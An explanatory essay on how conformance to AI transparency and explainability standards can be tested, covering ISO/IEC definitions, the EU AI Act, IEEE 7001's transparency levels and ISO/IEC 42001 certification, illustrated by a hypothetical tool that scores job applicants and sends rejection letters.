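# How conformance to AI transparency and explainability standards can be tested

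## What does it mean to test an AI system against a transparency standard?

A transparency standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what people should be able to learn about an AI system, including what it is for, what data went into it, where it fails, and why it gave a particular result. Testing a system against such a standard means checking, with a procedure that others could repeat, whether the people responsible for the system have done what the standard requires. Other industries have long worked this way. A laboratory can test a kettle for electrical safety because the relevant standard gives a limit for leakage current and a way to measure it. Transparency has no equally obvious quantity to measure. It depends on which information reaches whom and what they can do with it, and standards bodies and lawmakers do not all define it the same way.

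Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, based on their CVs and answers to a questionnaire. An employer that runs warehouses buys the tool and interviews the twenty highest-scoring applicants. Everyone else gets a letter, generated by the tool, giving the main reasons for the rejection. One of these letters goes to a woman who applied to be a shift supervisor. She did not buy or choose the tool and cannot inspect it, and the letter is all she will learn about it unless some rule entitles her to more. The tool's maker claims to follow a standard that contains the sentence "the system shall explain its decisions to applicants". What would someone have to do to find out whether that claim is true?

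### Standards, laws and testable requirements

A standard, taken alone, is voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best-known ones jointly, and a draft becomes an International Standard when at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote on it approve. A company can ignore the result without breaking any law. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can enforce it. ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, is a standard; the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is a law. (The Act calls the maker in the example the provider and the employer the deployer.)

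The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards that support particular legal provisions. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists such a harmonised standard, a company that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching part of the law. The company must still obey the law, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, but the burden of evidence shifts: the company can refer to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

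In the drafting convention for standards that Bisconti and Galisai describe, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The sentence about applicants uses "shall", so it is a requirement. If it used "should", the maker could send no explanations and still claim conformity.

But a requirement can bind a company and still be impossible to test. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2009), revised in 2026, tells drafters how to avoid this. Under the 2009 text, a requirement should be clear and precise enough for everyone to read it the same way. It should state a result, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, and a method for checking whether the object meets them. Any interested party, whether the manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body, should be able to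 run the test, and their results should be comparable.

The sentence about applicants does badly by this measure because it gives no deadline, no definition of an explanation, no limit on how many applicants may go without one, and no test method. A drafter following the guidance might write: "Within seven days of a rejection, the system shall send the applicant the two factors that lowered the score most; when an assessor corrects those two factors in a sample of 100 applications, the score shall rise in at least 95." These numbers are made up, but they have the advantage of being specific enough to dispute, while "explain" is too vague to dispute easily.

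*IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft of the IEEE 7001 standard for autonomous systems, treats transparency as a "measurable, testable property" and describes separate levels of transparency for each of five groups, from users to accident investigators.

Bisconti and Galisai also give several reasons why AI standards seldom look like the kettle standard. Many AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so a test cannot require identical results. They suggest that standards treat reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. For the ranking tool, this would mean running one application many times and checking that the score and the stated reasons stay within a set tolerance. Developers also update models often, which can make a result from launch day worthless a few months later. And a general standard cannot set a threshold that suits every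 sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that sector standards set the thresholds. This division is sensible, but where no sector standard exists, the assessor has no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

### Who assesses what

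The general term for such checking is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". An assessment can also find that the requirements are not fulfilled. Its object can be a product, a process, a set of data, an organisation or a claim. The choice of object matters a great deal, because an assessor may look at how the maker trains its staff and keeps its records without ever examining the ranking tool.

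Testing, in this vocabulary, means determining one or more characteristics of the object according to a procedure. A tester might feed the tool 100 prepared applications and count the letters it produces. Inspection leaves more room for judgement, because the inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, relying on professional experience where the requirement is general. A recruitment specialist, for example, might read the letters and decide whether they explain anything. An audit is broader still: the auditor gathers relevant information, perhaps from interviews, written procedures and logs, and objectively evaluates how far the organisation or system fulfils the requirements.

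If the assessment shows that the requirements are met, someone can issue a statement of conformity. In the vocabulary, this is called a declaration when the maker issues it and a certification when an independent body does. Accreditation states that the assessors themselves are competent and impartial. Certification does not necessarily involve testing, since a certificate can rest entirely on an audit of an organisation. A statement of conformity is also not, in itself, a legal guarantee.

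ISO/IEC also classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the tool. When the maker checks its own tool, that is a first-party activity, even if the maker hires an outside consultant and controls the work. The employer, as a purchaser, would be a second party. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. The rejected applicant has no obvious place in this scheme. The closest match is among the examples of second parties, which include consumer organisations and regulators that protect the public.

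How much outsiders trust a test result depends partly on whether the tester is independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders, including the public, do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. But if an external audit takes place after release, the harm from a fault may have spread before anyone corrects it.

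### Transparency, explainability, interpretability, auditability

For testing, transparency means giving true, relevant information about an AI system to someone who needs it, in a form they can use. The official definitions are looser, and their wording has changed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defined transparency as the property that appropriate information about a system is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. In September 2025, ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, replaced "made available" with "communicated". Two months later, the same committee published ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, which again uses "made available".

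An auditor would notice the difference between making information available and communicating it. If the maker posts the ranking criteria on its website, it has made them available, but that doesn't show that anyone has communicated them to the woman with the rejection letter. None of these wordings contains the word "true".

The taxonomy is a structured list of items that a company might disclose about a system, its models, its data and its social and environmental context. ISO/IEC concentrates on the transparency of the system, which it separates from the transparency of an organisation, meaning how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions. It also accepts that not every item suits every case. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming a funder, and an organisation may weigh the drawbacks of a disclosure against its benefits. An auditor therefore cannot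 treat every missing item as a failure.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told why a system produced a given output. Its definitions also differ in ways that affect the test. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, describes it as a system's ability to "express important factors" behind its results in a way that humans can understand (ITI, 2022). TS 6254 defines it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under the ITI definition, an assessor could look mainly at what the tool puts in its letters. The newer TS 6254 definition refers to a specific audience, and it is hard to see how an assessor could apply it without asking who the audience is and what they comprehend.

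TS 6254 also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that actually affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it affected the system. By the specification's definition, an explanation may express either. So if the applicant lacks a first-aid certificate, and that would be reason enough to reject a shift supervisor, the letter may cite the missing certificate and count as an explanation even though the tool marked her down for something else. ISO/IEC acknowledges that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This can be reasonable, since a person who wants to challenge or change a decision has little use for a description of a neural network. But a maker can then satisfy the definition of explainability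 with a letter that misleads the applicant about why the tool marked her down.

Interpretability has no settled meaning. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses explainability as the umbrella term and notes that some circles call the same thing interpretability. It defines intrinsic interpretability as the property of a model whose criteria and decision process are intelligible from its own structure or content. A points table that gives five points for each year of experience would qualify. A structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even if anyone may download it.

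Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to be systematically and independently evaluated against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. It depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The ranking tool could be opaque to applicants and still be auditable if its maker keeps every model version and score and lets an assessor use them.

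### How far the documents agree

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents from 2019 to 2024 to see whether they share a notion of transparency. Four of them are the AI Act, the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, ISO/IEC's terminology standard and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical concerns in system design. The other three came from the OECD, the German association VDE and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The researchers drew up 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to training data or names affected non-users as an audience. At least two researchers analysed each document and marked every criterion "yes", "no" or "unclear". Disagreements went to a group of at least five.

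No two of the seven documents have fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All except IEEE 7000, the only one not written specifically for AI, include explainability of outputs. In all seven, transparency must suit its audience, but the audiences are often left vague. Only four clearly name testing or auditing organisations among those who should receive information, and only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly name regulators. But all except the ISO/IEC terminology standard explicitly include people who, like the rejected applicant, are affected by a system they don't use. The researchers' examples of such people include job candidates whose documents an AI system rates.

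Genovesi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the documents were written. The drafters mostly proposed measures and let the concept of transparency emerge from them, instead of first defining the concept and its goals. The AI Act sets general requirements and leaves concrete technical measures to standards, but an auditor who consults the standards for detail may find that they are general too.

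A comparison of seven documents supports only tentative conclusions. The researchers call it a pilot study, acknowledge that the ratings required interpretation, and did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 or the transparency taxonomy. The three documents in which they found no clear definition of transparency (those of the OECD, VDE and Fraunhofer) are not laws, and a framework for classifying AI systems may not need such a definition. The "unclear" marks are more troubling for an auditor because they indicate passages that the researchers could not interpret consistently even after discussing them. Two auditors working separately are unlikely to interpret those passages more consistently.

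### Four questions about one sentence

An auditor could test the requirement "the system shall explain its decisions to applicants" by asking any of four questions, each of which needs its own evidence: whether the information is there, whether it is true, whether the explanation matches the system, or whether the reader understands it.

The easiest test is whether the information is there. The auditor draws 100 rejections at random from the employer's records and checks whether each file contains a letter stating at least one reason. She can require all 100 to pass, and a clerk could do the counting. But a letter saying only that other candidates were a better match would also pass, unless the requirement defines what counts as a reason.

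Suppose the letter to the would-be supervisor states that she has no first-aid certificate and that a recruiter reviewed her application. The auditor can check these factual claims against the CV and the log of what the recruiter opened and when. ISO/IEC calls this verification, the confirmation of truthfulness through objective evidence. Verification also covers the documents behind the letter, such as the maker's account of the data it used to train the tool.

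The explanation may still be wrong even if both claims pass the check. Perhaps the applicant has no certificate and the recruiter did open her file, but the tool gave her a low score because of a two-year gap in her employment. The auditor can't discover this from records alone and needs to run the tool. The auditor adds the certificate to a copy of the application, runs it again and sees whether the score changes, then restores the original, closes the employment gap and runs it once more. This measures fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the system computes.

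To learn whether applicants understand the letter, the auditor has to test people rather than the tool. She might give the letter to thirty job seekers, ask each what the applicant could change before applying again, and count the right answers. The result of such a comprehension test depends on whom she recruits, since thirty personnel managers would presumably do better.

Success on one question is poor evidence about the others. A complete printout of the model's parameters would match the computation exactly, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. A clear but unfaithful letter may be worse than no letter, because the better she understands it, the more likely she is to pay for a first-aid course, apply again and get the same low score. The sentence in the standard does not specify which of these things its drafters wanted, and an auditor on a fixed fee has an obvious reason to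 only count letters.

What an assessor can ask also depends on what she gets to examine, and on this the main standards and laws differ.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (standard) | The system, separately for each group of people | No fixed assessor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (standard) | The organisation and its management of AI | The organisation itself, then a certification body if it wants a certificate |
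| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (law) | The system and the documents about it | Usually the provider; in some cases a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates; public authorities can also check |
| ISO/IEC 12792 (standard) | Documents: which items of information the organisation discloses | No fixed assessor |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (technical specification, guidance only) | Outputs and the explanations of them | No fixed assessor |

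## Can the transparency levels of IEEE 7001 be tested?

Among the documents in the table above, IEEE 7001 comes closest to giving an auditor something to test. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, began work on it in 2016 and published it in March 2022 as the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It is free to download. According to IEEE (2022), the general principle is that people should always be able to find out how and why a system came to act as it did. The standard defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human oversight. This includes care robots, driverless cars, chatbots and medical diagnosis systems, and the scope explicitly includes systems that can cause economic or reputational harm. The applicant-ranking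 tool is therefore in scope, even though a person conducts the interviews.

The best guide to the thinking behind the levels is *IEEE P7001*, which Alan Winfield, the working group's chair, and twelve co-authors published in 2021, when the standard was still a draft. The draft defined transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, meaning someone with an interest in the system. The information had to be "honest", relate to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and reach the stakeholder in a form and at a level of abstraction meaningful to them. By August 2021 the drafters had replaced "honest" with "truthful". Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, worked from that later draft and found no significant differences between it and the published standard on the points they studied.

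The new word suits an auditor better, since a maker can honestly believe a false account of its own product. But the change made little difference in substance, because Winfield and his co-authors had already explained "honest" as excluding anything false or deceptive. With either word, the definition covers all four of the auditor's questions about the rejection letter, from whether the information is there to whether the reader understands it. ISO/IEC's definitions of transparency are much narrower.

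### Five groups, each with its own scale

The drafters thought transparency could be measured only for a particular audience. They chose five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), people who certify a system as safe, people who investigate accidents and other incidents, and the lawyers and expert witnesses who deal with the aftermath. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

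For users, the wording changed between the draft that *IEEE P7001* describes and the one that Schor and colleagues used.

| Level for users | Draft of June 2020, shortened, for robots only | Draft of August 2021, for all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
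| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | A function gives a brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if ...?" | A function gives a brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
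| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation adapts to the user's needs and context |

The later wording differs partly because it covers systems in general rather than robots, but it is also vaguer. An assessor can check whether there is a manual, but to check for "accessible information" she must first decide what counts as accessible, and to whom.

In the 2020 draft, a higher level for users does not necessarily include the lower ones. A designer may offer the level 2 simulation instead of the level 1 manual, and a robot that explains its last action, as level 3 requires, may come with no manual. A tester therefore cannot tell from "level 3 for users" alone whether the user also gets a manual or a simulation.

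The scale for accident investigators is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. In the shortened version for robots, level 0 means no transparency. Level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident and can play it back. Level 2 requires a log, with dates and times, of the robot's sensor inputs, its users' commands and its outputs to the actuators, the parts that move it. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions to the log and requires the logging system to follow an existing open or industry standard. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. Level 5 requires the designers to supply tools that help investigators visualise the log.

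*IEEE P7001* describes the other three scales mainly through examples. To reach level 1 for the general public, a system must make clear that it is a machine, and for level 2 it must also provide information about the data it collects. Certifiers need documents showing how the designer checked that the system works correctly and suits its purpose. At higher levels, they get a simulation of the system and may need the source code and anything else needed to repeat the checks. For lawyers and expert witnesses, level 1 is a certified quality management system, level 2 is an ethical risk assessment, level 3 is a set of ethical governance processes, and level 4 is a complete audit trail for all of these.

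The drafters meant level 1 to describe what a well-designed product of the time already had, or could easily have, and the upper levels to challenge designers. In 2021 they described the "why" and "what if" functions as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today a maker can attach a language model to almost any product and have it answer both questions fluently, so levels 3 and 4 have become much easier to reach, at least if the answers don't have to be correct.

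### The test and the minimum for compliance

Each transparency level specifies a property, and the assessor determines whether that property is demonstrably present. The test has no partial credit or numerical thresholds.

This works better for the investigators' scale than for the users'. The investigators' levels mostly name pieces of equipment and the contents of a log. An assessor can open the log, look for dates, sensor inputs and commands, and expect a colleague to find the same ones. The users' levels depend much more on words like "accessible", "brief" and "adapts to the user's needs", which describe a relation between the product and a person, so an assessor can't check them by examining the product alone.

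A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, which is a very low bar. Level 1 for lawyers and expert witnesses requires a certified quality management system, so the maker of the ranking tool could apparently qualify with an ISO 9001 certificate, which concerns a company's general quality management, and tell applicants nothing. *IEEE P7001* accepts that so little transparency might be enough for some harmless, narrowly limited uses. But it calls a simple statement that a system complies "misleading" and says the claim should list the level for each group, together with the evidence.

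That list comes from a System Transparency Assessment, one of the standard's two procedures, which examines an existing system. The other, a System Transparency Specification, is done before or during design and sets the levels the system should reach. *IEEE P7001* illustrates the specification with an invented company, nextVac, that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes. The company visits such places, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and then sets its targets at levels 1 and 2 for users, level 2 for the general public, level 3 for certifiers and accident investigators, and level 4 for lawyers and expert witnesses. For two of the groups, it also records why it aims no higher. For instance, it doesn't plan to log the reasons for the robot's decisions because the cleaner will have few behaviours and will not learn.

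An auditor should ask for such a specification whenever there is one. Without it, the auditor can report that a product meets level 2 for investigators but can't show whether level 2 is enough. The drafters leave that judgement to an ethical risk assessment of each product, reasoning that a system that could hurt people needs more transparency than one that could not.

### From a toy bear to a hiring tool

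As an example assessment, Winfield and his co-authors assess RoboTED, an imaginary robot teddy bear with an internet-based chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might get in. The bear also kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and his co-authors assume that the designers have since added one.

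RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents receive a manual that covers the risks, and parents and children can use an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it powers up or wakes. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, along with descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it. It also reaches level 2 for accident investigators because of its new log, and for lawyers and expert witnesses because of its risk assessment.

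The example is only an outline, but in it the manual meets its level if it exists and covers certain topics. The outline mentions no check on whether the manual's statements about the bear are correct, or whether a child can follow the online guide. A company can also reach level 2 for lawyers by carrying out a risk assessment and making it available, whatever it then does about the risks.

The ranking tool can go through the same procedure. The first difficulty is classifying the rejected applicant. She isn't a customer, but the standard counts people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system as users, and she filled in the tool's questionnaire. The standard's credit scoring scenario also recommends levels from the users' scale for explaining decisions to loan applicants. So she is probably a user, and so is the recruiter who works with the tool every day. If the maker has a good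 set of documents, the assessment might look like this, with the wording about robots applied to software by analogy.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users: recruiters | 1 | A manual describes what the tool takes into account and how it treats, for example, incomplete CVs |
| Users: applicants | 3 | A letter gives each rejected applicant the main reasons for the rejection |
| General public | 2 | The questionnaire opens with a notice that software will score the answers; a web page lists the data that the tool collects |
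| Certifiers | 2 | The maker will show certifiers a technical specification and a report on how it checked the tool |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A log stores every application, recruiter command and score, with date and time |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | The maker holds an ISO 9001 certificate |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. A letter that arrives a week after the decision is hardly an "immediate" explanation, and a strict assessor would refuse level 3 for that reason alone. Level 1 for investigators requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, which has no obvious counterpart in a program that reads CVs, yet the scale is cumulative, so the higher levels depend on meeting it. If the maker had decided for itself who the users were, it could have named only the recruiters and left out the applicants' row, and the rest of the table would still have been true.

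The investigators' row also deserves attention despite its respectable level, because at level 2 an investigator could look up the applicant's score but would find no reasons for it. nextVac's excuse is that its vacuum cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn, but the maker of a tool that learned from past data how to score people could not use that excuse.

The applicants' row matters most to the would-be shift supervisor. Suppose, as before, that her letter gives a missing first-aid certificate as the reason for her low score, when the actual cause was a two-year gap in her employment. An assessor who checks only that the letter exists, is brief and gives a reason will award the level. The assessor should not award it, because false information doesn't count as transparency under the standard's own definition. But the test includes no procedure for finding out that the reason is false,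 so the assessor would have to supply one, such as rescoring the application with the gap closed. The level also doesn't measure how good the explanation is. A letter that names the two decisive factors can't be ranked above one that mentions "experience", because the test records only whether a reason is present.

*IEEE P7001* reports that the working group found it hard to foresee what some stakeholders would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. Its members also disagreed over whether a system should supply bare records or explanations, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors and biases. They also noted evidence that explanations can make people trust a model too much. A system that meets a higher transparency level for users could therefore leave them worse off if its explanations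 are persuasive but wrong.

### What designers made of the levels

Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, the people who would have to implement the levels. Like the standard, they used "designer" broadly, to include developers, product managers and entrepreneurs. They then interviewed 22 of the 40. Each interviewee considered one level from 1 to 3 and one scenario from the standard's appendices, either a video website that moderates content or a company that scores loan applicants. The standard recommends all three levels for users in both scenarios.

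Only four of the 22 interviewees found their level appropriate. Another 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not. More than half thought the levels gave too little information to build anything from.

One of them was a software engineer with thirty years' experience at a large American technology company. Asked about level 1, he wanted to know what kind of users these were, what information they needed and wanted, whether they preferred reading or video, and whether any of them had a disability. On whether he had provided accessible information, yes or no, he said, "Nope, can't answer that question". This is close to a direct report that the test fails, even at the level that was supposed to be easy. He had no finished product in front of him, however. An assessor with the manual would have more to go on, but she would still need answers to most of his questions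 before she could call it accessible.

The same engineer imagined a malicious colleague who follows the specification to the letter. If there were three or four reasons for refusing a loan, this colleague could pick the one most likely to offend. A product manager who looked at level 1 in the loan scenario said it lacked advice on how applicants could improve their score. Without that advice, he thought, the information would only frustrate them and serve to justify the company. Both complaints apply to the rejection letter, but it would still meet the requirements of its level.

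The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. The drafters expected each level to be generally harder to provide than the one before. As expected, more of the designers who answered rated level 5 difficult (26 of 32) than level 1 (6 of 32). But more rated level 2 difficult (16 of 32) than level 3 (11 of 31) or level 4 (12 of 31). A higher transparency level for users therefore does not reliably show that a maker has put in more effort.

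These figures support only limited conclusions. Schor and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, most of the participants worked in Europe, and some combinations of scenario and level came up in only one interview. Participants who found a level inappropriate did not necessarily find it untestable. The researchers did not set out to assess the standard, and nobody in the study tried to grade a real system. The engineer's list of unanswered questions is more useful to an auditor than the percentages.

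### What has followed

Winfield and his co-authors can reply to complaints about vagueness that they wrote IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. It had to cover both vacuum cleaners and medical diagnosis programs, and they expected narrower standards to fill in the detail. A 7001.1 or 7001.2 would inherit the general definitions and make them precise for, say, vehicles or healthcare. They proposed the appearance of such standards as one measure of success. Bisconti and Galisai recommend much the same division of labour. A standard for recruitment software, for example, could specify who counts as a user, how soon "immediate" is, and how many reasons a letter must give.

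More than four years after publication, no such standard seems to have appeared. The IEEE 7001 web page (IEEE, 2022) lists no active projects for the working group. There also seems to be no published assessment of a real product against the levels, so the example to follow is still the fictional RoboTED. Companies may have used the levels internally without publishing the results.

The closest thing to a follow-up concerns the investigators' scale. Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a first draft of one for robots that interact with people, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. The draft specifies the format of each entry down to the number of characters, so an assessor could check a log against it by machine. This makes it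 far easier to test than anything in the users' scale. But nearly all the interesting contents are optional, including the robot's sensor readings and its decisions with the reasons for them. An entry with little more than dates, times and a checksum (a code for detecting corrupted data) would satisfy the draft. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so an investigator who arrives late may find the relevant ones gone.

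IEEE runs a certification scheme that covers transparency, CertifAIEd, and names Vienna as the first city to earn its mark, but the scheme does not certify the levels of IEEE 7001. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes IEEE 7001 only as a complement to the ethics certification programme from which CertifAIEd came. IEEE (2022) published the scheme's transparency criteria as an *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, with a notice that they are not an IEEE standard. The specification describes the criteria as independently developed, and its bibliography does not include IEEE 7001, although Eleanor Watson, who chaired the group behind the criteria, also co-wrote *IEEE P7001*.

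Under CertifAIEd, an assessor first judges how much harm a system could do, which determines how many requirements apply. The assessor then scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 is usually enough to pass. These scores are easy to confuse with the levels of IEEE 7001. A CertifAIEd score of 3 means that the evidence meets the baseline, while level 3 for users in IEEE 7001 means that the system can explain what it has just done.

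Some of the scheme's requirements would help the rejected applicant more than a transparency level would. For example, users must be able to challenge a decision effectively, and the operator may not use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency. But the evidence is mostly documents, such as manuals, policies, logs and terms and conditions. Another item of evidence is the absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which a product could meet simply because it is new.

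IEEE's later work also grades transparency but does not set the levels for a sector. According to the IEEE Standards Association, the Joint Specification V1.0 replaces pass or fail with grades on six principles, including transparency.

Without a sector standard, a buyer can supply the missing detail. The employer in the example could write a System Transparency Specification into its contract with the maker of the ranking tool. The specification could name rejected applicants as users, require level 4 for investigators so that the log contains the reasons for every score, and forbid the maker to overwrite an entry until the deadline for complaints has passed. An auditor could check each of those terms, but would still have to find out whether the logged reasons were the ones that actually produced the scores.

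## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about transparency?

An employer too small to set contract terms with the maker of the ranking tool can still ask for a certificate. Several large AI companies hold one for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in 2023. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. The certificate covers only that system, so an auditor could certify it without testing any particular model or product.

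The top management of a certified company must adopt an AI policy. The company must also assess risks, including the possible consequences of its AI for individuals and society, audit itself at planned intervals and correct the faults it finds. But it largely sets its own targets. For example, the maker of the ranking tool might adopt the objective "every customer receives the current user guide within two days of a release". An auditor could confirm that the maker meets this objective without checking whether the guide is correct.

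### Six controls on information

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are organisational measures for dealing with risk. None of them contains the word "transparency" or "explainability", but six concern information that people outside the company receive, supply or might need.

| Control | What the company must do | What an auditor might find at the maker of the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
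| Technical documentation | Decide which documentation each group needs (users, partners, authorities) and provide it in a suitable form | A specification for authorities and a guide for recruiters |
| Event logs | Decide in which phases to keep logs, and at least keep them while the system is in use | A log of applications and scores |
| Information for users | Decide what information users need and provide it | The same guide, and a notice that software scores the answers |
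| External reporting | Give interested parties a way to report harmful effects | A complaints form on the website |
| Communication of incidents | Draw up a plan for telling users about incidents | A two-page plan with names and deadlines |
| Information for interested parties | Determine and document its obligations to report information about the system | A list of the relevant laws and contracts |

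Most of these controls require the company to decide something and write it down. Read literally, the last one only requires the company to list its reporting obligations, although its AI policy must also include a commitment to meet them.

The rejected applicant fares worse under ISO/IEC 42001 than under IEEE 7001, where she probably counts as a user. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists "AI subjects" separately from AI users, and she fits better among the subjects. She can use the complaints form, because interested parties include anyone affected by the tool, but the incident plan doesn't have to cover her. No control requires the maker to explain a decision to her, although the standard mentions explainability elsewhere, for example as an objective that a company may choose. The maker could therefore earn the certificate without sending applicants any letters.

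The controls also don't require the information to be true. The implementation guidance in Annex B says that documentation "should be up to date and accurate" and that the company should check that its information for users is too. But a company may modify this guidance or replace it with its own approach without justifying the change. A strict auditor could argue that false information defeats the purpose of the controls on information for interested parties, which is to help people understand and assess risks, but she would still have to discover that the information was false.

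A company can also leave out whole controls. Its Statement of Applicability lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The company may exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no law or contract requires it. The maker might drop external reporting on the grounds that applicants can complain to the employer. An auditor should object if the maker's risk assessment mentions unfair rejections, but she has no fixed list of controls to enforce. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and a buyer who sees only their certificates won't notice.

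### How the audit proceeds

Two further standards govern certification bodies, the firms that audit companies and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems in general. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement to it, adds rules for AI. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) assesses certification bodies with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which reproduces requirements from both standards.

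The maker first proposes a scope, the part of its business that the certificate will cover. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. But if the maker also sells a program that scores video interviews, it could seek certification for the ranking tool alone.

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mainly through documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. LRQA, a certification body, tells clients in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* to expect a visit that usually lasts two days and includes an opening meeting and a review with top management. The auditors then report in writing whether the company is ready for stage 2.

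Stage 2 tests whether the company does what it promises in its documents. The auditors interview staff, observe work and examine a sample of records. At the maker of the ranking tool, they might pick fifteen dates and ask for each day's log, follow one complaint from the web form to its resolution, and ask a developer who approves changes to the user guide. The certification body agrees the audit dates with the client in advance. The client normally provides a guide, who accompanies the auditors and may arrange the interviews.

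If three of the fifteen logs are missing, the auditors record a nonconformity. They must tie it to a specific requirement and describe the evidence, but they may not suggest the cause or the remedy. The company has to work those out itself. The certification body must verify the correction of a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it can accept a plan for the correction. People who did not carry out the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

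A certification cycle usually lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years, often without covering the whole management system again, and a recertification audit in the third. It can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the company that they saw only a sample, which leaves some uncertainty. EY CertifyPoint, another certification body, wrote on an ISO 9001 certificate it issued to Google that, because of the limits of sampling, the certificate gives no assurance about how well the company performs. Outsiders also learn little about what the sample contained. The certification body confirms a certificate's status and scope on request, but keeps the audit findings confidential unless the client agrees to release them.

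### A false sentence that survives

Suppose the maker's guide for recruiters contains the sentence "The rejection letter gives the factors that lowered the applicant's score most." The sentence is false because a separate part of the program picks the reasons from a list of plausible ones, as it did for the applicant for shift supervisor, and nobody at the company has noticed.

The guide has a version number, an owner and an approval date, and the employer received it on time. The developer the auditors interview describes the approval procedure correctly, and the records match his account. The auditors therefore have nothing to report under the control on information for users, so the sentence stays in the guide.

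A management system audit is good at catching false statements about what a company does, because the company's records and staff can contradict them. If the maker of an AI tool says, "We check the accuracy of our rejection letters every quarter," auditors can ask for the last four reports and record a nonconformity if there is only one. A false statement about what the tool computes can be much harder to catch, because there may be no record that contradicts it.

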